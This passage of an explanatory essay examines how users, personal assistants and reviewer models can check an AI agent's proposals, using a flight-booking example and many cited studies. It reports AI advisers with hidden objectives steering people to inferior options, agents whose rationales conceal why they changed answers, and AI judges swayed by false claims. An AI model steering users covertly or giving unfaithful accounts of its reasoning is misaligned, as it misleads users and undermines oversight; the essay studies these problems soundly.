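| After choosing, people read the best case for the other option | Those whose values favour that option switch | Switching has little to do with their values |
| People analyse new data to which the agent's argument doesn't apply | They reconsider the method | They repeat their earlier choice |

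For the second experiment, before the agent said anything, researchers would have to record what people cared about. They could also ask people to decide again weeks later without the agent. This follow-up would need a comparison group who made their first choice alone, because Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that scientists' assessments of research ideas change over time anyway.

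Both readings probably describe some of the participants, and what would help depends on which one applies. People who weigh arguments but have heard only one side need to hear the other. A second argument may not help those who aren't weighing them, because they may ignore it too. They need a reason to think before the agent offers an answer.

### Recording a view first

KIberblick advises users to write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent. The trial gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Participants who had taken a side ended up with the agent's option 94% of the time when it agreed with them and 60% of the time when it disagreed. If agreement and disagreement were equally common, they would end up with the agent's option in 77% of cases, compared with 86% across all decisions. So people with a prior view were still easy to sway, though somewhat less so than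 participants overall. The difference may not come from stating a view, since those who did so might have been more confident to begin with.

Randomised studies of tasks with right answers give better evidence about making people think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people making decisions about the nutritional content of meals: they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or click to request it. These methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most.

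*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Recording a reading did not lengthen the task.

Rejecting correct advice is clearly harmful when someone is reading an X-ray. It matters less in a judgement call, where neither option is correct, but the reluctance to consult a colleague suggests people may become attached to whatever they wrote first. A traveller who writes "I prefer A" might then defend A against good reasons to change. Writing "missing this meeting would cost me about £1,000" could avoid this, though none of these studies tested it. That sentence records a value instead of a conclusion, so the traveller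 can still choose either flight after learning more about them.

Even if a record doesn't reduce the agent's influence, it can help users notice when they have changed their minds. A user who wrote down A and then approved B can ask whether a new fact persuaded them or only the way the agent put its case.

### Making the case for each option

An agent can also give the arguments without choosing an option. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), Miller criticises systems that "recommend and defend" because users tend either to accept the recommendation without question or to reject it outright. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes *evaluative AI* instead. The system helps to eliminate unlikely options, and the user then picks a possibility to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. For a suspicious mark on the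 skin, the system might leave melanoma and two other diagnoses on the list, show what supports and contradicts each one, and let the doctor decide.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on the *weight of evidence*, which measures how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

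Suppose an irregular border occurs in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other marks. Its weight in favour of melanoma is the natural logarithm ln(0.60 / 0.20), or about 1.1. A feature that occurs in 10% of melanomas and 40% of other marks has a weight of ln(0.10 / 0.40), or about −1.4, which counts against the diagnosis. In experiments, people who saw this evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right.

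A second experiment was less encouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that showed evidence for and against each option only when the user requested it. People made limited use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. Participants in the Anthropic trial also often failed to ask about alternatives, so an agent that waits for a request may not help the people most likely to defer to it. Showing the case for and against each option by default, as Palod and colleagues did, seems safer.

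These experiments had right answers, and the weight of evidence assumes that a hypothesis is either true or false. "B is the better flight" isn't true or false until we know what the user values. For a judgement call, the agent would have to separate the facts from the values that give them importance. For example, it might write:

> Option A saves you £80. Option B lowers the risk of missing the meeting from 12% to 2%. On price and risk alone, B is worth it if missing the meeting would cost you more than about £800. A also has a connection and leaves before seven.

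The user has to supply one number, which they know better than the agent does, and two users could read the same text and choose different flights. An agent can still favour one option by choosing which facts to include. A personal assistant matched to the user's values might notice this, but it could have biases of its own.

The agent's recommendation can also be valuable, and withholding it makes most sense when the remaining disagreement is about values. If an analyst's code contains an error, the agent should say so. But the agent has to recognise which kind of question it is facing, and an agent that always picks the same measure may not detect that there was a choice.

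### Disclosing the agent's lean

Users can't easily tell when an agent's advice is biased. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions. Two of the three AI advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one of these also used established influence techniques. These two advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred an inferior option by about five to eight. Yet in the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of people called them helpful. Each decision in the experiment had a best option by design, so the advisers did real harm. In a judgement call, users would be even less likely to notice the bias, because the result wouldn't look like a mistake.

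Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't test disclosure, an obvious response, and research on human advisers gives reason for caution about it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who could see the jars better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. An AI agent might not exaggerate after a disclosure, but users would still have to decide how far to discount its advice.

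A general notice such as "I may have preferences about methods" would be hard to use for this reason. A more specific one could state which option the agent favours, how consistently it does so, and why a competent person might choose another. An analyst who read "This agent nearly always measures productivity by yield per hectare", for example, would know where to look for an alternative. The agent's own report of its preferences may be unreliable, given the mixed evidence on introspection, but a developer can measure them by running the same task many times, as the researchers did when they found the same five choices in 91% of runs. Turner suggests that analysts can already get some of this information by giving their agent standing instructions to make such choices explicit and explain why the analyst might choose differently.

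People who rely on the finished work also need this information. An employer may treat an analyst's signature as evidence of independent judgement, but the trial gives reason to doubt that it is. KIberblick recommends recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which the person examined. A manager who saw that the analyst had tried only the agent's preferred measure could ask for the estimate under the other one before deciding whether to extend the programme.

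## How a personal assistant can refine a proposal

A personal assistant may already know some of the values that a judgement call depends on, and can use them to test and improve a proposal before the user sees it. Suppose the proposing agent assumes that missing the meeting would cost this user £500, and adds the expected loss to each fare:

- Option A costs £180 + 0.12 × £500 = £240.
- Option B costs £260 + 0.02 × £500 = £270.

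The agent therefore proposes A. But the assistant knows that the user would pay £40 to avoid the early start, and the agent's calculation doesn't include this preference.

### From the first proposal to the revised one

The assistant can work through seven steps:

1. Split the rationale into premises. The case for A rests on the two fares, the two risks, the £500 and an unstated premise, that nothing else about the flights matters to this user.
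2. Check the facts. The assistant opens the fare pages and delay records, and compares the agent's account of its search with the action log.
3. Look for preferences and constraints that the agent lacked. Here the assistant finds the £40.
4. Ask the agent "why not B?" It answers that B costs £30 more overall, so any omitted advantage of B worth more than £30 would reverse the choice.
5. Recompute. A now costs £240 + £40 = £280 and B still costs £270, so B wins.
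6. If a value is missing, ask the user for it only if the answer could change the choice.
7. Return the revised proposal with the change marked.

*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) describes a formal version of the first two steps. The user asks a critical question about the plan, the planning program gives an argument in reply, and the user can then object to parts of that argument. The dialogue ends with a verdict on the explanation and sometimes on the plan. An assistant could take the user's side in this dialogue. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) distinguishes confident participants, who assert anything they can construct an argument for, from cautious ones, who accept a claim only if they can't construct a counterargument. A reviewing assistant should be cautious, and it also has to look for unstated premises, since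 the agent never argued that the early start didn't matter.

In the third step, the assistant needs to distinguish preferences from constraints. A large enough saving can outweigh a preference, so the assistant can account for a dislike of leaving at 06:40 by adding £40 to the cost of A. But if the user has to take a child to school at eight, no saving makes up for leaving that early, and the assistant should remove A from the list.

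Either the assistant or the agent can do the recomputing. The assistant can rank only the options it knows about, whereas the agent could search again and might find a 09:00 flight that neither had considered. If the agent works for a company that sets prices, however, the assistant should be careful about what it reveals. Telling the agent that the user wants to leave after eight gives the company less to exploit than saying the user would pay £40 more to leave later.

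B wins by only £10, so the result also depends on the agent's £500. If *m* is the cost of missing the meeting and *c* is what the user would pay to avoid the early start, B is better when

0.10 × *m* + *c* > £80

With *m* at £500, the break-even value of *c* is £30. With *c* at £40, B wins only if missing the meeting would cost more than £400. The revised proposal should therefore include the break-even point as well as the new choice:

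> The proposal has changed from Option A to Option B. The agent chose A because its total expected cost was £30 lower, counting a missed meeting as £500. It did not know that you would pay about £40 to avoid leaving at 06:40. With that included, A costs £280 and B costs £270. If avoiding the early start is worth less than £30 to you, A is still the better option.

### When a question is worth asking

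Suppose the assistant doesn't know about the £40 and thinks avoiding the early start is equally likely to be worth £0 or £60 to this user.

| Value of avoiding the early start | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £240 | £270 | A |
| £60 | £300 | £270 | B |
| Average | £270 | £270 | Equal |

If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected cost is £270 whichever flight it picks. If it asks, it can choose A at £240 in the first case and B at £270 in the second, for an average of £255. Asking therefore lowers the expected cost by £15, so the assistant should ask if the user would pay less than £15 to avoid the interruption.

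If the two possible values were £0 and £20, A would cost £240 or £260. A would beat B either way, so asking the question would have no value even though the assistant was still uncertain.

The assistant can use the same method to compare questions. Suppose it is also unsure how much missing the meeting would cost, and thinks £300 and £700 are equally likely. Asking only about the meeting would be worth £10, and asking only about the early start would still be worth £15. Asking both questions would also be worth £15, because once the assistant knows about the early start, the same flight is best whether missing the meeting would cost £300 or £700. So the assistant should ask only about the early start.

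Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this approach to decide when a language-model agent should interrupt its user. The agent weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the user's effort in giving it. Many other agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Developers have to tune that threshold for each task, and it doesn't account for how much is at stake. In tests on flight booking, online shopping, medical diagnosis and the game of 20 Questions, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points on the paper's utility scale when questions placed a high burden on the user.

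A related method measures how far an answer moves the agent's beliefs towards the user's true goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that, without such a measure, models tend to ask generic, safe questions and learn little from the answers. The measure requires knowing the true goal, so it suits training examples better than live use. The paper also says the agent should ask only when the answer is likely to improve its next action. This condition matters because asking the user to choose between £0 and £20 would reduce uncertainty without changing the flight.

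All these calculations depend on what the assistant already considers possible. If it wrongly assumes that this user doesn't mind early starts, it will assign zero value to asking about them and never ask. An assistant that has little evidence about a user should therefore consider a wide range of possible preferences.

The break-even point also makes the question easier to answer. The assistant can ask, "Is avoiding the 06:40 start worth more than £30 to you?" instead of asking the user to put a price on sleep. A yes or no settles the choice, though mentioning a figure may influence the answer.

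### Reconciling two pictures of the situation

The assistant and the agent disagreed because they understood the user differently in one respect. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, study such disagreements as *model reconciliation*. A model here describes the task's starting situation, its goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. If a person and a machine both plan perfectly but the machine's best plan looks poor to the person, their models must differ.

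In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model. Every correction has to agree with the machine's model, and an explanation is *complete* if the machine's plan is the best one in the corrected model. Their software looks for the smallest complete explanation by changing the person's model a little at a time and testing whether the machine's plan has become the best one.

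Suppose a user who doesn't mind early starts believes that A costs £200 and carries a 20% risk of missing the meeting. Valuing that risk at £100, they put A's total at £300 and expect the agent to propose B at £270. Correcting the fare alone to £180 lowers A's total to £280, so they would still prefer B. Correcting the risk alone to 12% lowers it to £260, so they would prefer A. The smallest complete explanation is therefore "the risk is 12%, not 20%", which can leave out the mistake about the fare.

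Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Its tucking action does both. A person who thinks the robot can simply drive away will think tucking is a wasted step. To make the plan look right, the robot only has to explain that moving requires a tucked arm.

However, the smallest explanation can fail once the person learns more. Suppose they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan would then seem to lack a step, although everything they had learned was true. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define *monotonic* explanations, which stay complete whatever remaining differences the person discovers. These can be longer, but a user about to buy a nonrefundable flight has good reason to want one.

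A machine can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan the person already expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) compared these approaches in a later paper with the same main title, using a simulated rescue robot whose supervisor had an outdated map. On average, the robot's best routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the map. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while routes that already looked best on the outdated map needed none but had a cost of 16.

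In one experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking a teammate's map. Those asked only to show that the route was correct and the best available usually marked every difference. Those who also had to use as little information as possible usually found the smallest complete explanation. In another, 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether a route was the best or merely workable. Those who requested an explanation mostly judged correctly. But every route was workable, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would help people reject an unworkable one.

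### Whose picture should change?

The rescue robot should correct the supervisor's map because it has seen the rubble, but when the disagreement is about a preference, the user should usually correct the software. If software treated every disagreement as the user's mistake, it might try to convince someone who hates early starts that they don't mind leaving at 06:40. In the 2017 paper, the person can negotiate a change to the machine's model instead of accepting its correction. A personal assistant can use evidence to resolve disagreements about facts and defer to the user on what matters to them.

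The original method also assumes that the machine knows the person's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic, since users would find it a burden to describe everything they believe. Its robot uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, where the user's model differs from the robot's. A personal assistant's record of the user can help with this prediction, but it may be out of date.

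Another assumption is that people recognise the best plan once they have the right facts. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) accepts that people aren't perfectly rational, but reports that studies have found these explanations useful in many situations. Finding the best plan isn't always possible even for machines. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that no general procedure can always find it for *hybrid* systems, which combine gradual changes, such as a draining battery, with sudden ones, such as a switch turning on.

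The user and the agent may therefore need a less demanding agreement. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes reconciliation as a search for agreement on some property of the decision, not necessarily that it is the best one. For example, they might agree that flight B meets all the user's constraints without establishing that no better flight exists.

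### Answering "why not?" with a revised plan

When a user suggests an alternative, they ask a question and also reveal something about what they want. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) presents a planning tool that uses both. In the paper's example, a fire chief wants to send small and big fire engines, post on social media and address the press in person. The tool explains why this plan won't work by giving the smallest set of facts that rules it out. One of these facts is that a social media post makes a separate press address unnecessary.

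The tool then treats the rejected plan as evidence of the chief's preferences and offers three ways to revise it:

- It can generate the valid plan that keeps as much of the chief's suggestion as possible. The display marks the actions it kept in green and those it dropped in red.
- It can show each set of conflicting actions, such as the two types of fire engine, and ask which one to remove.
- It can list the largest combinations of the chief's actions that would work together, and let the chief choose one.

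The first method needs no further questions, but the tool may drop the actions that matter most to the chief. The other two methods let the chief choose what to lose, but they take more work for both the chief and the tool. On an ordinary workstation, the software took about 30 seconds to find all the conflicts or all the workable combinations for this four-action plan, and the search grows quickly as the user adds actions. If the chief's plan is valid but scores worse than the tool's in the agent's model, the chief can keep it anyway. This suits a judgement call, where a worse score may only mean that the model lacks a preference.

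Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations, but not the revised plans, on 35 students planning a delivery. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the tool hadn't chosen their plan, and 20 asked why it had chosen its plan over all others. The plan made sense only in light of two facts that the researchers had withheld. Of the students who learned these facts one at a time, 83% accepted the plan, compared with 42% of those who learned both together. The groups were tiny and the students chose which explanation to read, so this only weakly suggests that spreading out the facts helps.

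*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a conventional planner. The language model translates the user's question into a formal one, the planner works out the answer, and the language model puts that answer into ordinary words. Users can ask why the plan leaves out a goal, whether they could add it, what would happen if they did, and how to make room for it.

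The answers come from *minimal conflicts* and *minimal corrections*. A minimal conflict is a group of goals that can't all be met together, though they could be if the user dropped any one of them. A minimal correction is a group of goals the user can drop to make the rest possible, with none dropped unnecessarily. Suppose our user wants a fare under £200, a departure after eight and less than a 5% chance of missing the meeting. With only A and B available, the low fare conflicts with each of the other two goals. The user can therefore give up the low fare and take B, or give up both other goals and take A. An assistant can explain this trade-off without knowing how much the user values each goal.

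In a study by Fouilhé and colleagues, 131 people planned a family's afternoon with too little time for everything. There were 19 possible goals, and only the participants knew how many points each was worth. About half asked questions in ordinary language or picked from a language model's suggestions, while the rest used fixed questions and answers. The conversational group rated their explanations as more helpful for improving the plan, but their plans did not score significantly higher (20.8 points versus 20.5, out of a possible 27).

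People who asked more questions in the conversational version scored higher, but they may have been more motivated. The language model correctly interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't test whether its summaries matched the planner's answers, and they turned off the feature that lets users add new goals in their own words. An assistant would need that feature to handle "I don't want to get up at five" if nobody had listed early starts as a consideration.

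### Learning from corrections

A user's correction can also improve later proposals. Suppose the assistant's figures are right, early starts are the only consideration it missed, and the user changes A to B. The assistant can infer that avoiding the early start is worth more than £30 to them. If they later accept another early flight that is £70 cheaper after allowing for risk, avoiding an early start is presumably worth less than £70. Together, the two decisions put the value between £30 and £70, provided that the user's preference is stable and they considered both proposals properly.

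Accepting a proposal is usually weaker evidence of a user's preferences than correcting it, because people often approve proposals out of habit. The assistant also loses evidence if it replaces every early flight before the user sees it, because the user then can't show that they no longer mind early starts. Including the original proposal and the break-even point gives them a chance to object.

It is harder to tell what a correction means. The user might have switched to B because they dislike connections, because missing this meeting would cost them £1,000, or because they have slept badly all week. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent recommends a run and the user says, "I don't want to go running because it is raining". The agent may have had no data on the rain.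 Or it may have had that data but no record that this user avoids running in the rain where possible, or that they never run in it. Each possibility calls for a different change to the agent.

Wolff and colleagues propose a dialogue to find the cause of an error. The agent states the goal, the action it recommends and the circumstances it took into account, and the user picks the item that is wrong. If the agent had treated that item as certain, it shows the stored information the item was based on, and the user removes whatever is false. Otherwise, the user says what the agent should have concluded instead. The agent then checks whether it had ranked this alternative too low, had no rule that would suggest it, or had such a rule but its conditions weren't met. It asks only for the information needed to fix that problem.

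For the flight, the assistant could ask whether the user objects to the 12% risk, the £500 or the early start. If the user objects to the early start, it can ask whether this applies to every trip. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that their agent doesn't yet distinguish permanent changes from temporary exceptions, and that users shouldn't be able to change rules that keep the agent safe. They haven't tested the dialogue with users. The dialogue also relies on stored rules that the agent can inspect, so an assistant based on a language model would need a separate, editable record of the user's preferences.

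An assistant can also make a first guess from the situation. Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2023), in *Using psychological characteristics of situations for social situation comprehension in support agents*, studied a calendar assistant that recommends which of two overlapping meetings to attend. The assistant describes each meeting by characteristics such as duty, sociality and the likelihood of criticism. They found that these characteristics could help predict a meeting's priority and form the basis of an explanation, for example that people usually put meetings with more duty first. An assistant could use such a prediction to recognise that £500 is too low for an important meeting. But knowing a meeting's priority doesn't give the assistant a price, and what people usually do may not suit this user, so the assistant should present its guess as something the user can correct.

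### Matching the decision or matching the reasons

An assistant that knows the user's values can adapt its decision, its reasons, or both to fit them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) investigated which kind of match people want. They gave 121 adults in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

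One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers assumed that the party fitted the values of a participant who put caring for others above achievement. The first adviser matched those values in both its decision and its reasons, recommending the party because going would show that the participant cared. The second matched them only in its decision, recommending the party because going would help the participant's reputation. The third matched them only in its reasons, recommending staying at home because looking after a friendship also means not overextending oneself.

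Participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma. Then, for new tasks, they chose which adviser, if any, they would consult, let draft a message for their review, or let act for them. The last three columns of the table give each adviser's share of the choices in which participants picked an adviser.

| Task | Chose no adviser | Decision and reasons match | Only decision matches | Only reasons match |
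|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | Not an option | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Consult about personal messages | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consult about decisions affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft advice to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Act on personal messages | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Act on decisions affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When choosing whom to ask, people preferred the adviser that matched only their reasons to both of the others, by statistically significant margins. For the new tasks, no adviser had a reliable lead. Compared with the first choice, preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that matched only their reasons to the one that matched both.

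Park and colleagues suggest that people seeking advice may value a different conclusion based on values they share. The adviser may instead have recommended what these people wanted all along. The researchers inferred the matching decision from the questionnaire rather than from participants' own decisions about the dilemmas. For example, someone who generally puts friends first may still want to stay at home before an important presentation. The shift for new tasks is also hard to interpret, because people had read the advisers' replies to the dilemmas but had to guess how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

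The reluctance to delegate is clearer, because people considered the same six tasks when deciding whom to consult and whom to let act. They chose no adviser in 12% of cases for consulting and 38% for acting. People with stronger value priorities were also more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that sharing a user's values doesn't give an assistant permission to act on them. An assistant that knows about the £40 should therefore still propose Option B to the user before anyone books it.

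## Whether a refined justification can be trusted

When a personal assistant changes a proposal, or only its wording, the user reads a rationale that the proposing agent didn't write. There is an argument for distrusting it:

1. A faithful rationale gives the factors that determined the decision.
2. The assistant can't see how the agent reached its decision. It has only the agent's own account and the action log.
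3. Therefore, a rationale that the assistant rewrites may read better and be less faithful.

Suppose the agent chose Option A because A came first in the search results, but said it chose A "because it is cheaper". The assistant then works out that A also has the lower expected cost, £240 against £270, and changes the reason to "A costs less even after allowing for the risk of missing the meeting". The new reason is a better argument for A, but it could mislead the user about what the agent will propose next time, because the agent didn't use that calculation to choose A.

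The second premise is slightly too strong. The log can rule out some reasons, and an assistant with enough access could test others by rerunning the agent with the flights in a different order. But few reviews will include such tests, so the argument still applies to an assistant that keeps the agent's decision and improves its reasons. Replacing the agent's explanation with another sensible one also loses some information about the agent, because a model's own explanations predict its decisions slightly better than another model's do.

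The argument is much weaker when the assistant remakes the decision. The assistant chose option B because adding £40 for the early start brought A's cost to £280, compared with £270 for B. Those reasons determined the new proposal, and the assistant can report them without knowing why the agent originally chose A. Anyone can test the report by removing the £40 and checking that A is cheaper again.

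However, the assistant's reasons cover only its own part of the work. The choice of B still depends on the agent's £500 figure and the agent's search, so the assistant could faithfully explain why B beats A and still leave the user with the wrong flight. The user therefore needs to be able to tell which reasons are the agent's and which are the assistant's.

### A record of the change

The assistant can keep the two apart by storing a record behind the short notice that the user sees:

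| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's proposal | Option A |
| Agent's reason, copied word for word | "Lowest expected cost: £240 against £270, counting a missed meeting as £500" |
| What the assistant added | Avoiding the 06:40 start is worth about £40 to the user |
| Where that came from | The user's answer to a question about an earlier trip |
| New proposal | Option B, at £270 against £280 |
| Reason for the change | The £40 is more than A's £30 advantage |
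| Accepted from the agent unchecked | The £500, and that no other flight is suitable |
| What would reverse the change | An early start that matters less than £30, or a missed meeting that costs less than £400 |

If the assistant had reviewed A and kept it, the record would still show the agent's reason in the agent's words, followed by what the assistant checked. Merging the two would produce the kind of rewritten rationale that the argument is against.

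The record should also include objections that brought no new facts. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had AI agents estimate a figure in a company's accounts, then told them that a colleague disagreed but gave no reason. Agents that changed their estimates usually derived the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of their rationales mentioned the colleague. Someone who read only one of the others would take it for an independent calculation. Wang therefore recommends logging the whole exchange, including every challenge and override. As with the action log, ordinary software should keep this record so that the assistant can't edit it.

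### When review makes things worse

A record shows what the assistant changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. Suppose the agent's proposals are wrong in 20% of cases, and the assistant overturns 5% of the right ones. Suppose also that it always finds the right answer when it overturns a wrong proposal, which is generous. Then

wrong outcomes = 0.20 × (share of errors missed) + 0.80 × 0.05

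| Errors the assistant misses | Wrong proposals that survive | Right proposals it spoils | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| 70% | 14% | 4% | 18% |
| 80% | 16% | 4% | 20% |

An assistant that misses 30% of the errors halves the number of wrong outcomes. If it shares the agent's blind spots and misses 70%, it barely reduces that number, and at 80% it doesn't reduce it at all. An assistant that misses 70% changes 10% of all proposals, and two in five of those changes replace a right proposal with a wrong one.

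The same assistant can make a more accurate agent's results worse. If only 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the assistant misses 30% of those, 1.5% of outcomes are wrong because of missed errors. Another 4.75% are wrong because the assistant spoiled a correct proposal. The total is 6.25%, compared with 5% without review.

### Can an agent check its own work?

The easiest way to review an agent's answer is to have the agent do it, but early attempts at self-correction had mixed results. In 2023, methods such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, improved some answers. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues then found that models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make it worse. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction based on a prompted model's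 own feedback, except on tasks exceptionally well suited to self-correction.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that researchers have used "self-correction" to mean both improving an answer with outside feedback and finding a mistake alone. A model that improves its answer after a search, a failed program or a person's comment might not have found the mistake by itself. To test whether the travel agent can find its own mistakes, a user could ask "are you sure?" without giving it new information, such as the airline's current fare page. Developers can also train models to correct themselves, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists several reinforcement learning methods for doing so.

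Part of the difficulty seems to be that models treat their own text differently from text by others. *Cross-Context Review* describes a study by Tsui (2026) in which 14 open models without reasoning training often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that appeared to come from someone else. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. One remedy would be to have the same model review the proposal in a new conversation, as if another agent had written it.

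A new conversation doesn't remove the whole problem, though. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers that six models had given to questions about medical images. They judged each answer in a new conversation, without being told which model had written it. They were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, possibly because they misread the image again.

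Better models don't necessarily find their own mistakes more easily, because the mistakes they still make are harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. On difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that errors by Claude Sonnet 4 were easier to catch than those by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates are out of date.

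### Judging proposals before the result is known

A flight proposal has to be judged before anyone knows whether the user will reach the meeting. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models worked as research agents, reading seven new papers on language technology and proposing 415 small experiments. The agent set a threshold for each experiment's result and stated the probability of passing it. It also ranked its proposals in groups of five. Separate agents then tried to run every experiment, regardless of rank.

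Kanke scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better. If an agent gives an experiment a 70% chance of passing and it passes, the score for that forecast is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

The agents scored 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 from using the pass rate on the other papers as the forecast. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the written proposals, did about as well, with a difference of 0.006 and a 95% interval that included zero. Reading the code and searching the literature therefore gave the agents no measurable advantage. Averaging the forecasts of six different models gave a slightly better score of 0.179.

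The agents' rankings were also unimpressive. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that the AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment that the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agents ranked this first-written experiment at the top in 47% of cases, which resembles the travel agent's preference for the first flight in the list.

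So the agents were better at producing worthwhile proposals than at choosing between them. This means that a reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's reasoning may be at little disadvantage, not that the agents judged their own proposals worse than an outsider would. Kanke notes two limits on this conclusion. AI models made all the judgements of quality, and each proposal had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, which may have given the fresh copy most of the information it needed.

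### Adding a different model

A different model should help most if it makes different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

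Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Using a different kind of program may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model, although some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

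Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had apparently written them all, reviewed them in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a new session. But the two models found partly different errors, and one review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

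The experiment has some weaknesses. Song has no raw output from Claude's reviews, and he excluded one run because he couldn't confirm that its findings were what the model had written. His re-analysis also weakened his earlier claim that a new session helps. Claude's score, which combines errors found with false alarms avoided, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, which was not a significant difference.

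Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, and extra reviewers can also raise more false alarms. Suppose a second reviewer checks everything approved by the earlier assistant, which misses 70% of errors. The second reviewer also overturns 5% of the right proposals it sees, so the share of all proposals that are right but get overturned rises from 4% to 7.8%. If it catches half of the remaining errors, wrong outcomes fall from 18% to 14.8%. But if it tends to miss the same errors as the assistant and catches only a tenth of those remaining, wrong outcomes rise to 20.4%, slightly worse than with no review.

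### False claims about the work

A reviewer that can inspect the evidence may still be misled by what someone says about it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether other agents had completed their tasks. Depending on the task, the models could run code, query databases, search the web or open files. They judged each case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The models then judged the case again after reading a sentence claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

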